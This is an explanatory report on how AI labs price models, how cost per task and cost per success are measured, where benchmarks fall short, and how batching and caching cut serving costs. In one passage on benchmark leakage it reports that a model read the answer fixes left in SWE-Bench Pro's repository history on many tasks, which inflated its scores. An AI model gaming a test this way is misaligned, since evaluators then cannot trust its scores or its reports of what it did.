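# Cheaper AI Models Without Stronger Ones: Efficiency Gains at the Frontier and How Labs Compete

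## Tokens, prices, costs and capability

Large language models are programs that read and write text. The companies that train them, called labs, charge for access by the amount of text processed. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading labs, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), released a run of models whose main selling point was a lower price. These releases led to a claim about the whole industry, that labs now report large cost savings while their strongest models do not improve to match. When both companies released cheaper models on the same day in September, Mills (2026) wrote in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that AI companies were "pivoting to a new focus: cost", and Nolan (2026) described the releases in *What AI slowdown?* as "not a major step up in capabilities".

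Testing the claim requires measures of both cost and capability. Several measures of cost are in use, and they can move in opposite directions. Capability is usually measured by benchmark scores, which have their own problems.

### How labs sell models

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Labs publish one price per million input tokens, which the customer sends, and another per million output tokens, which the model generates. These prices, before discounts, are called list prices. Output costs more than input, and five times as much for every model in the table below.

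Most labs also publish a third, much lower price for cached input. This price matters because of agents, models that work through a task in many steps, running commands or editing files as they go. At each step the agent's software sends the model the entire history of the task so far, so a file opened at step one is sent again as input at every later step. Caching lets the provider store the processed form of that history and charge a fraction of the input price to reread it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Rereading it costs a tenth of the input price on most models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The same page gives the example of an hour of coding on Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50, or about $0.35 if 40,000 of the input tokens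 come from the cache.

Each lab sells a family of models at several tiers, from a flagship down to a small model for bulk work. OpenAI and Anthropic listed these prices in the autumn of 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
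| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

An input token on Astra costs a hundred times as much as one on Luna. The price of a single model also varies with the service. Anthropic halves it for customers who can wait for their results, and doubles it on some models for customers who want output up to 2.5 times faster.

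Customers can also choose a reasoning effort, a setting for how much text the model generates while working on an answer. Much of this text is hidden reasoning, which customers pay for as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens across runs with reasoning switched on. Effort changes how many tokens a task uses but not the price per token, as OpenAI notes on its rate card. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different settings and compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra effort could not improve the success rate. On software repairs that it solved at every setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from $0.27 a task to $1.24 as effort rose, partly because its average number of steps rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The widest gap they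 found between the cheapest and most expensive settings was 42-fold. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna needed about four times as many steps without reasoning as it did at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

### Four meanings of "cost"

When people report that AI has become cheaper, they may mean a drop in the list price, the cost per task, the cost per successful task or the provider's serving cost.

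The list price is the easiest measure to look up but the least informative, partly because the token is not a fixed unit. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7. It may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, so the same document can cost about a third more as input even if the list price is unchanged.

Cost per task is what a buyer pays for one attempt:

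cost per attempt = (fresh input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Some providers also charge a fee for storing text in the cache. Cost per task depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price, so it can rise while the list price stays the same. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token rates, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. Cost per task can also fall faster than the list price. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5 per token of input and output, but Anthropic says it costs about 40% less per task, because it uses fewer tokens and its price for cache reads is 60% lower.

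The model with lower token prices can even cost more to use. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, ran several models on the 30 questions of AIME 2026, an American mathematics contest for school students. At default settings, Claude Sonnet 5 cost 7.0 cents a question and GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.3 cents. Yet even after the July 30 price cut in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, Terra's list prices were $2 for input tokens and $12 for output tokens, against $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cost more partly because its default effort is high and Terra's is medium. Moon also cites a broader study, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen et al., 2026), in which the model with the lower list price cost more in roughly a third of 336 comparisons.

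In 2026 labs cut their cache prices more than their other token prices, so how much users save depends on the share of their spending that goes to cache reads, and estimates of that share differ. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts it at 96 to 99% for coding agents, and infers that Anthropic's 75% cut to Fable's cache price in September made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that across 2,700 runs of a coding agent, 96.3% of the input came from the cache, but cache reads made up only a little over a third of the bill. Output was 2.7% of all tokens but 51.1% of the bill, and fresh input was another 13.4% of the bill. With the same mix of tokens at Fable's prices, the September cut would save about a quarter. Woolf's range looks more like a share of tokens than a share of dollars. For cache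 reads to reach 96% of spending at Fable's old prices, an agent would have to reread about 1,200 cached tokens for every token it wrote, and Smékal's agent reread about 35. Smékal's runs were short bug fixes on one model, Kimi K3, and very long sessions would raise the cache share, though probably not that far.

A single attempt may fail, so buyers who need a finished task care about the cost per success:

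cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for retries. If each attempt costs C and the success rate is R, a buyer who tries until the task is done always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − R, for a third with probability (1 − R)², and so on. The expected total is C × (1 + (1 − R) + (1 − R)² + …), which equals C ÷ R.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A costs $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Model B costs twice as much for each. Model A needs more steps and more text to do the same job, and it succeeds less often.

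| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 tokens, $0.20 | 50,000 tokens, $0.20 |
| Cached input | 1,000,000 tokens, $0.20 | 500,000 tokens, $0.20 |
| Output | 60,000 tokens, $0.60 | 40,000 tokens, $0.80 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $1.50 |

Model B has twice the list price of model A and costs 20% more per attempt, but it costs 40% less per success. A would be cheaper per success only if its success rate rose above two thirds.

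The formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a failure at no cost. If checking each attempt costs a dollar, that dollar is added to C before the division, and the cost per success rises to $5.00 for A and $2.75 for B. Expensive checking therefore favours the more reliable model. When checking is cheap, starting at a low effort setting becomes more attractive. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a verified failure solved at least as many tasks as always using the top setting, at lower cost for most of the proprietary models.

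The formula also assumes that retries are independent. When they aren't, an average success rate can mislead. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the other half. Its success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per success. But the tasks it can solve need only one attempt, and retrying the others never works.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculate cost separately for each problem. A model's cost-of-pass on a problem is the expected cost of one correct solution, and it is infinite if the model never succeeds. To estimate it, they run the model on the problem repeatedly, multiply the average token use by the token price, and divide by the share of attempts that succeed. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert, whose fee sets an upper limit.

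Their results show the same pattern as the worked example, but with real models. For adding two-digit numbers, the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B (one that anyone can download and run) beat every more expensive model they tried. For a problem from the 2024 AIME contest, a buyer with access to only that model and a human expert would expect to pay $15.33. Replacing Llama with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with more expensive tokens, lowered the expected cost to $2.03. Tracking this expected cost over time shows how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls.

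These are all costs to the buyer. Providers don't publish their serving costs, which are what they spend on hardware and electricity to run a model. OpenAI did attribute its September price cuts to improvements in caching and inference (the running of a trained model), and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to serve than Opus 5. But prices can change for other reasons. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% five weeks after announcing the model. Either cheaper serving or a thinner profit margin could explain that cut, and outsiders can't tell which from the price alone. OpenAI presented its August price cut to GPT-5.6 Sol as a promotion, guaranteed for three months.

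Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) reason in *The Price of Progress* that because any company can host an open-weight model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware it needs. Price is therefore a sensible guide to hardware costs for open-weight models, but this gives at best a comparison for Claude or GPT, which only their makers and a few partners sell.

### What a benchmark score shows

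Capability is the level of performance a model can reach on hard tasks when cost is no limit. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they substitute the model's score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

A benchmark can't distinguish between models that reach its maximum score. Claude Fable 5 answered all 30 of Moon's AIME questions correctly, so a better model could not have scored higher. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy still runs from 88.4% to 100%. In Smékal's study, the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which suited a study of cost but would make the tasks nearly useless for ranking strong models. Gundlach and colleagues correct for the compression of scores near the top by transforming each score Y to ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)), which makes a step from 98% to 99% count as much as one from 50%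 to about 67%. The correction cannot help at 100%, where the transformed score is infinite. A saturated benchmark will by itself produce the pattern this report examines, in which the strongest models bunch together at the top while the cost of getting there keeps falling.

Scores can also be too high if test questions were in the training data, because a model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Moon noticed that Sonnet 5, at low effort, answered two questions from the 2025 AIME in about ten tokens each, far too few to work out the answers. The questions in the same positions on the 2026 exam took it 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon treats this as a warning sign but not proof.

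Answers can leak through the test environment as well. The original SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, left each code repository's history in place, and that history could include the fix the task asked for. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh", one of the highest settings. When they removed the history and restricted network access, its score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models did worse at their highest setting. So part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning came from looking up the answer.

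Even on a clean test, scores are hard to compare because they depend on each model's effort setting. The results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page mostly uses each model's highest available effort, but on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, it compares 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort with 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. The difference in effort may explain some of that gap. The highest setting doesn't always score best, though. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but at xhigh it solved 73. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once, so the three-task difference could easily be luck. The two settings still differ in cost, so a score should be reported with the cost at the same effort level.

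The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 beats the cheaper Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, when graded against a checklist. It also reports that Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work.

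## When a model counts as cheaper but not more capable

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three have lower list prices than the models they replaced, but their capability results differ. Opus 5.5 went to the top of an independent ranking, Sol stayed below OpenAI's flagship, and Luna scored below its predecessor in one outside measurement. Whether a release counts as "cheaper but not more capable" depends on which model it is compared with, and a graph of score against cost helps to separate these comparisons.

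### The cost–capability curve

Take one benchmark and one date. For every amount a buyer might spend on a task, find the highest score that any model on sale reaches for that amount or less, trying each model at each of its effort settings. The line through these scores is the cost–capability curve. If model m at effort setting e scores s(m, e) and costs c(m, e) per task, the curve at date t is:

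F_t(C) = the largest s(m, e) among models on sale at date t with c(m, e) ≤ C

The curve never falls as C rises, because a buyer with more money can still choose the cheaper option. It goes flat once C reaches the cost of the best model at its best setting. The height of the flat part is the ceiling, the best performance available at any price.

A new model can lower the cost of a score that buyers could already get, which moves part of the curve to the left. It can also raise the highest score available at any price. Some releases do both, and others do neither because a rival model already scores as high for the same money.

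A better model at an unchanged price adds new capability only if it beats the highest score any existing model has reached, and usually it doesn't. Suppose $1 buys a score of 50 and $2 buys a score of 60, and a new model scores 60 for $1. Buyers who spend $1 now get a better model, and buyers who want a score of 60 now pay half as much. Both changes reflect the same shift in the relationship between price and score, and the highest existing score may be far above 60.

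A lab can often choose whether to use an efficiency improvement to make its model cheaper or more capable. In a hypothetical case, a lab's best model writes up to 400,000 tokens on a task, at $10 per million tokens, and solves 60% of a benchmark. Its score drops by eight percentage points each time the token limit is halved. The lab doesn't offer a higher limit because it thinks few customers would pay more than $4 a task. Its engineers then halve the cost of producing a token, and the lab halves its price per token.

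| Tokens per task | Score | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44% | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 200,000 | 52% | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 400,000 | 60% | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 800,000 | 68% | not offered | $4.00 |

If the lab keeps its old limit of 400,000 tokens, customers get the same 60% score for half the money, and the release looks like pure cost-cutting. With the same engineering, the lab could instead add an 800,000-token setting that scores 68% at the old top price, which would make the release look like an advance. It could also split the gain between price and score by setting the limit at about 566,000 tokens, for a score of 64% at $2.83.

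The lab could also have offered 68% before the improvement, at $8 a task. So the highest performance on sale depends partly on what labs expect customers to pay. It can rise even if capability in the strict sense, the performance a model reaches when cost is no limit, stays the same.

### Three comparisons

The predecessor comparison sets a new model against the one it replaces in the same tier, as Opus 5.5 replaces Opus 5. It suits customers who already pay for that tier. A lab has little reason to replace a model with a worse one, so this comparison tends to show a gain in capability whether or not the highest available capability has risen.

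The market comparison sets the new model against the best one on sale that day from any company, at its best effort setting. It tests whether the new model raised the highest level of capability available. Its weakness is that the best model on sale may be only weeks old, so a release that would have set a record in August can miss one in September.

The in-house comparison sets the new model against the strongest one its maker has but does not sell, or sells only to selected customers. Anthropic's Mythos models, for example, debuted in June alongside Fable 5 as the company's most capable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic restricted access to them because of their advanced cyber and biological capabilities. This comparison matters for claims that a lab's research has stalled, since a lab can improve its best model for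 months without putting it on sale. But outsiders usually lack the scores, and the released model is weaker by definition, so the comparison can show only how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

In any of the three comparisons, a new model is "cheaper but not more capable" when it makes some level of performance cheaper and scores no higher than the model it is compared with.

### Claude Opus 5.5

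These are the list prices for the three September models and their predecessors, in dollars per million tokens:

| New model | Input | Output | Predecessor's input | Predecessor's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 (5.00 at launch) | 20.00 (30.00 at launch) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 (1.00 at launch) | 1.20 (6.00 at launch) |

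Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as performing at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 "on most work" and as "a major step up from Opus 5". When Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 to cut loading times on every page of a web app, Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. Opus 5.5 therefore does not count as "cheaper but not more capable" when compared with Opus 5, because it is both cheaper and better.

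The comparison with models already on the market is closer. Fable 5.1 had been Anthropic's flagship for the general public since the start of September, and its list prices of $10 and $50 are two and a half times those of Opus 5.5. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) found that the cheaper model's published scores mostly exceeded Fable's on tests of coding, office work and scientific reasoning. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 58 at its "max" effort setting. The top score on that index therefore rose. Yet Dubach (2026) noted in November that Anthropic still recommended Fable 5.1 for demanding reasoning and long agentic runs, and Opus 5.5 for most other work. Nolan's verdict that the September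 releases were no major step up is compatible with a small rise at the top of an index.

Franzen writes that Opus 5.5 outperforms both Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, but the benchmark lead he describes is over Fable 5.1. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of particular skills, and a broad average of office and coding tests would be weak evidence about those skills. It therefore remains unclear whether Opus 5.5 is more capable than Mythos 5.1.

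Opus 5.5's saving over Fable 5.1 also depends on the kind of work. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) lists cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens on Opus 5.5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. If both models use the same number of tokens, a session that mostly rereads its cache costs only a little over 20% less on Opus 5.5 at these prices, while one that mostly writes new text costs 60% less.

### Where the 40% comes from

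The 20% cut in list prices from Opus 5 would alone bring the cost of a typical task down to 80% of what it was. Anthropic reports 60% at default settings, so lower token use and cheaper cache reads, which fell from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, must account for a further 25% reduction (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

The split between these two depends on how much of the old bill went on cache reads. Call that share s. If a task uses exactly as many tokens as before, the cache reads now cost 0.4 of what they did and everything else costs 0.8, since Anthropic cut the price of writing to the cache by 20% too. The new bill as a fraction of the old one is:

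0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s = 0.8 − 0.4s

| Share of the Opus 5 bill spent on cache reads | New bill if token use is unchanged | Cut in tokens needed to reach a 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 72% | 17% |
| 35% | 66% | 9% |
| 50% | 60% | none |

If cache reads make up half the cost, the price cuts alone produce the whole 40% saving. Vonk reports Anthropic's statement that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. If so, such work would cost over 40% less even if Opus 5.5 used as many tokens as Opus 5. Anthropic's "typical workloads" therefore probably include a good deal of work with less caching. For short bug fixes, Smékal found that cache reads were a little over a third of the cost. At that share, the price cuts save about 34%, and the model needs to use only about 9% fewer tokens to reach 40%.

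Digital Matters instead attributes most of the saving beyond the 20% to Anthropic lowering the default effort setting from "high" to "medium". By the arithmetic above, fewer tokens can account for most of that remainder only if cache reads made up less than about 27% of the old bill. That is plausible for chat and writing documents, but the cache price matters more for long coding sessions.

Three days after the release, the Japanese developer suwa_nobu published a test of caching, *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*. Both models read a 25-kilobyte program and counted its functions, three times each. On the first run, which wrote about 60,000 tokens to the cache, Opus 5.5 cost $0.495 against $0.650 for the older model, a saving of 24%. On the later runs, which reread about 140,000 tokens from the cache, it cost about $0.030 against $0.073, a saving of 59%. The new prices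 for cache writes and reads account for both results, since the answer was only 93 tokens long and left little room for savings on output. A second task, which produced a list of about 1,800 tokens, was 32% cheaper. These are two small, undemanding tasks on one person's computer, but the savings fall on both sides of Anthropic's 40% figure.

Because the default setting changed, it is fair to ask whether Anthropic compared like with like. In Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic warns that the same effort level does not mean the same amount of thinking on different models. In its tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding and office work. If that is correct, comparing medium with high is the right way to measure the saving, because it holds quality roughly constant. A customer who keeps the old setting gets a different result, because the new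 model tends to think for longer on each turn at the same named level, especially at "xhigh" and "max".

Artificial Analysis' measurements, as Digital Matters reports them, are in line with this. At max, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task against 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run. Using 63% more tokens at 20% less each would make the bill about 30% higher if all tokens had the same price. At medium, Opus 5.5 matched the score that Opus 5 had reached at max, for a little over a fifth of the cost. Anthropic therefore made Opus 5's best performance much cheaper and also offered better performance for more money, which corresponds to offering both the cheaper 60% and the new 68% in the table of hypothetical prices above.

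These savings are less impressive if the original model was expensive, because there was more room to cut. Opus 5 led many benchmarks in July but cost more per task than most other models, though less than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI announced a 50% price cut, measured against the promotional prices of the GPT-5.6 models, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), which summarises the company's announcement. The GPT-5.6 launch prices, which Willison quotes from OpenAI, were higher, at $5 for input and $30 for output for Sol, and $1 and $6 for Luna. Compared with those launch prices, GPT-6 Sol is 60% cheaper on input and 67% cheaper on output, and GPT-6 Luna is 90% and 92% cheaper. Most of Luna's price drop therefore came before GPT-6, through cuts to the price of an unchanged model. An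 OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, that the new prices are permanent.

OpenAI reports capability gains over the predecessors. GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test built from conversations in which users had flagged errors. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, it scores 56.4% at max effort, 2.8 points above the 53.6% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, according to OpenAI figures reported by ewm.swiss. The only independent measurement available at launch was less favorable. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) concludes that Sol's capability was flat and Luna's had declined.

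These findings can both be right, because a model can make fewer factual errors in conversation and still do no better on a general index. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than its predecessor, but it is better only on OpenAI's tests, not on the outside one. Luna is also cheaper than its predecessor, but slightly less capable on the outside test.

OpenAI also says that Luna at higher effort matches GPT-5.6 Sol on the factuality test at about a hundredth of the cost. Luna's tokens cost a fortieth of what GPT-5.6 Sol's did at the promotional price. To account for the remaining factor of two and a half, Luna would have to use fewer tokens, or the comparison would have to use a higher price for Sol, such as its launch price.

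The market comparison is simpler for Sol and Luna. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September, was on sale at five times Sol's list price. OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, and Franzen describes both as less powerful than Astra, which OpenAI keeps for the hardest work. Neither was therefore more capable than the best model already on the market. They also did not surpass OpenAI's best in-house model, since that was at least as strong as Astra.

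Sol moved the curve to the left, and some of OpenAI's figures show by how much. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, Sol scored 68.8% at max effort, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 69.9% at best and cost roughly five times as much per task. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks across 47 software tools, Sol at xhigh effort beat Opus 5 at max effort for 9% of the cost.

The comparison with Opus 5 was out of date almost immediately because Opus 5.5 came out the same day. If Opus 5.5 could match Opus 5's best AutomationBench score for about a fifth of the cost, as it did on Artificial Analysis' index, Sol would cost roughly two fifths as much as Opus 5.5 for that level of work, compared with about a tenth as much as Opus 5. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI compared Sol at xhigh (60.5%) with Opus 5 at medium (60.3%), which doesn't show the best Opus 5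 could do. Comparing a model with the cheapest rival at the same score would better show how far the curve moved, but a lab has little reason to choose that comparison for its announcement.

Luna's place on the curve is harder to determine. At $0.10 and $0.50, it was among the cheapest models on sale, but Franzen's price table lists one version of Meta's Muse Spark at $0.10 and $0.20. Luna makes some level of performance cheaper only if it scores higher than that version of Muse Spark or needs fewer tokens.

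### The July models, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5

Labs were already selling models on efficiency before the September releases. In one week of July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) all released new models and stressed progress in both reasoning and cost efficiency, according to TechNews' *AI 競賽進入「省錢」時代，各家新模型拚成本效率* (2026), whose title refers to an era of saving money. These claims don't support calling the models cheaper but not more capable, because that label needs evidence that capability did not improve.

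OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series includes Terra, which counts as cheaper but not more capable, and Sol, which counts as more capable. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as OpenAI's flagship and Terra as a model for everyday work that competes with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. Terra launched at $2.50 and $15, which implies that GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, the same as Sol at launch. By OpenAI's account, then, customers could get GPT-5.5's performance at half the price or a better model at the old price. This is close to the hypothetical lab's choice between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, except that OpenAI sold the two options as separate models.

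Terra fits the label about as well as any release of 2026, though only against an older flagship, because it was a new middle tier with no obvious predecessor. Sol does not fit when compared with its predecessor, and whether it fits when compared with competing models depends on the test. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* reports a record for Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. By OpenAI's figures in ewm.swiss, Sol also beat Fable 5 by 13.1 points on Agents' Last Exam, and at medium reasoning it still led by 11.4 points for about a quarter of the cost. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, Sol at its maximum setting finished just under a point behind Fable 5 at about half the cost, so by that measure it was cheaper but not more capable.

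Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, a day before the others, and Mills reports that xAI pitched it on price for performance. It performed better than the previous Grok at the same price, $2 for input and $6 for output on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. The price list therefore showed no saving, but buyers could get a higher score for the same price, which makes that score cheaper, as in the example of the $1 model above. Grok 4.7 was not the most capable model, at least on the Artificial Analysis index, where Opus 5.5 took first place that week. Mills adds that within 24 hours the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had removed much of Grok's price advantage. Grok's output price was still 40% below GPT-6 Sol's, so Mills's point depends on how much work each model does per token.

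Six days after Opus 5.5, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, again keeping the price unchanged. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) lists the same input and output prices of $2 and $10, but reports that the cost per task falls by up to 30% because the model needs fewer tokens. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose to 70.6%, from 10.3% for Sonnet 5, giving Sonnet customers one of the largest improvements of the year. Anthropic sells the model as a complement to Opus 5.5, and it scores two points lower than Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of work from many occupations.

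The table applies the label to each release. The in-house comparison has no column, because no released model can beat its maker's strongest.

| Release | Label fits against the predecessor? | Label fits against the best model on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No, better at the same launch price | Yes on the Artificial Analysis index, no on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes, if GPT-5.5 counts as its predecessor | Yes |
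| Grok 4.7 | No, better at the same price | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No, cheaper and better | No on the Artificial Analysis index, nearly so on Anthropic's description |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes on the independent measurement, no on OpenAI's tests | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes on the independent measurement, with some loss of capability | Yes, if no rival matches its score for less |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No, better and cheaper per task | Yes |

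The last column contains so many yeses partly because labs sell models in tiers. A lab with three tiers puts at most one model at the ceiling in each generation, so the other two fit the label in the market comparison no matter how fast the flagship improves. Mills notes that AI companies have long cut the prices of older models and sold smaller, cheaper "flash" versions of large ones. If a lab releases its cheaper models a few weeks after its flagship, as OpenAI did after Astra, a reader who counts only that month's releases will see two cheap models and no advance in capability.

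## How models become cheaper to run

OpenAI credited its September price cuts to improvements in caching and inference, but neither it nor Anthropic published how much each improvement saved. Most measurements of savings therefore come from open-weight models, which outsiders can run and time on their own hardware.

The cost of serving a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by the cost per token. In a 2025 study of open-weight prices, Gundlach and colleagues divided the cost per token into the number of active parameters and the cost of running each one. Active parameters are the numbers learned in training that the model uses to produce a given token. A lab can therefore cut costs by running the same model more efficiently, building a model that uses fewer parameters per token, or training a model to finish in fewer tokens.

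### Memory and batching

A model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory and use it in a multiplication and an addition. The reading usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that can read 5,000 gigabytes a second and do 2,000 trillion operations a second. Reading all 50 gigabytes takes a hundredth of a second, so one user gets at most 100 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those 100 tokens uses only 0.5% of the operations the chip can do in that second. Faster memory would therefore speed up this user's output far more than faster arithmetic would.

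Batching puts the idle arithmetic to work. The server reads the parameters once and applies them to many users' texts in the same pass. But each user also has a cache of the conversation so far, and the chip has to reread that cache for every new token. Users can share the parameters but not their caches. If each cache takes up 5 gigabytes and the chip costs $4 an hour, the numbers look like this:

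| Users at once | Data read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 GB | 91 | 91 | $12.22 |
| 8 | 90 GB | 56 | 444 | $2.50 |
| 32 | 210 GB | 24 | 762 | $1.46 |

Going from one user to 32 cuts the cost per token by a factor of eight, but each user's text arrives at about a quarter of the speed. Most of the data in the last row is cache, so a design with smaller caches would save more from here on. With 1-gigabyte caches, serving 32 users would cost $0.57 per million tokens. Some open-weight models already use such designs. In some of its layers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention, which needs the cache, with a method whose stored state stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

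Batching leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged but slows the response to each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. With five requests at a time, each user received 160.9 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, each user received 31.9, while total output rose 61-fold. The wait for the first token also grew, from 0.2 to 9.2 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the normal range for that wait at 0.2 to 5 seconds in services that run agents. The rack's record output is therefore useful mainly for work that nobody is waiting for, which Anthropic sells at half price.

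Because of this trade-off, Nexithon Technologies prefers to measure goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every speed target. As load increases, total output can keep rising after goodput has started to fall. Better scheduling can raise goodput without new hardware. Providers can process new prompts and write tokens on the same chips, where the two jobs compete, or give each job its own chips. TaiChi, a serving system that combines both approaches, achieved up to 40% more goodput than the better of the two alone.

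A lab can pass these savings on or spend them on a bigger model. In the table, doubling the number of parameters would almost double the cost of a token for a single user, but with 32 users it would add only 24%, because they share each read of the parameters.

### Caching repeated input

Before a model writes anything, it has to process the prompt and build the cache. A server that throws the cache away has to rebuild it from an agent's whole history at every step. Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. Without reuse, the server processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 10.1 million. With perfect reuse, it processes only the 200,000 new tokens, about a fiftieth as many. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) note in *PrefixBench-H100* that repeated input also comes from system prompts (a developer's standing instructions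 for every conversation), document search tools and ordinary chats with several turns.

Quilici and colleagues measured how much reuse servers achieve by replaying 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 input tokens and produced 413 output tokens. A server with NVIDIA's B300 chips handled 384 sessions at once and found 91% of the input in its fast memory and 1.4% in slower memory. A server with the older B200 handled 196 sessions and found 73% in fast memory and nearly 20% in slower memory. The B300 has 50% more fast memory, but its cache held about twice as many tokens (43 million against 22 million) because the model's parameters take up the same space on both.

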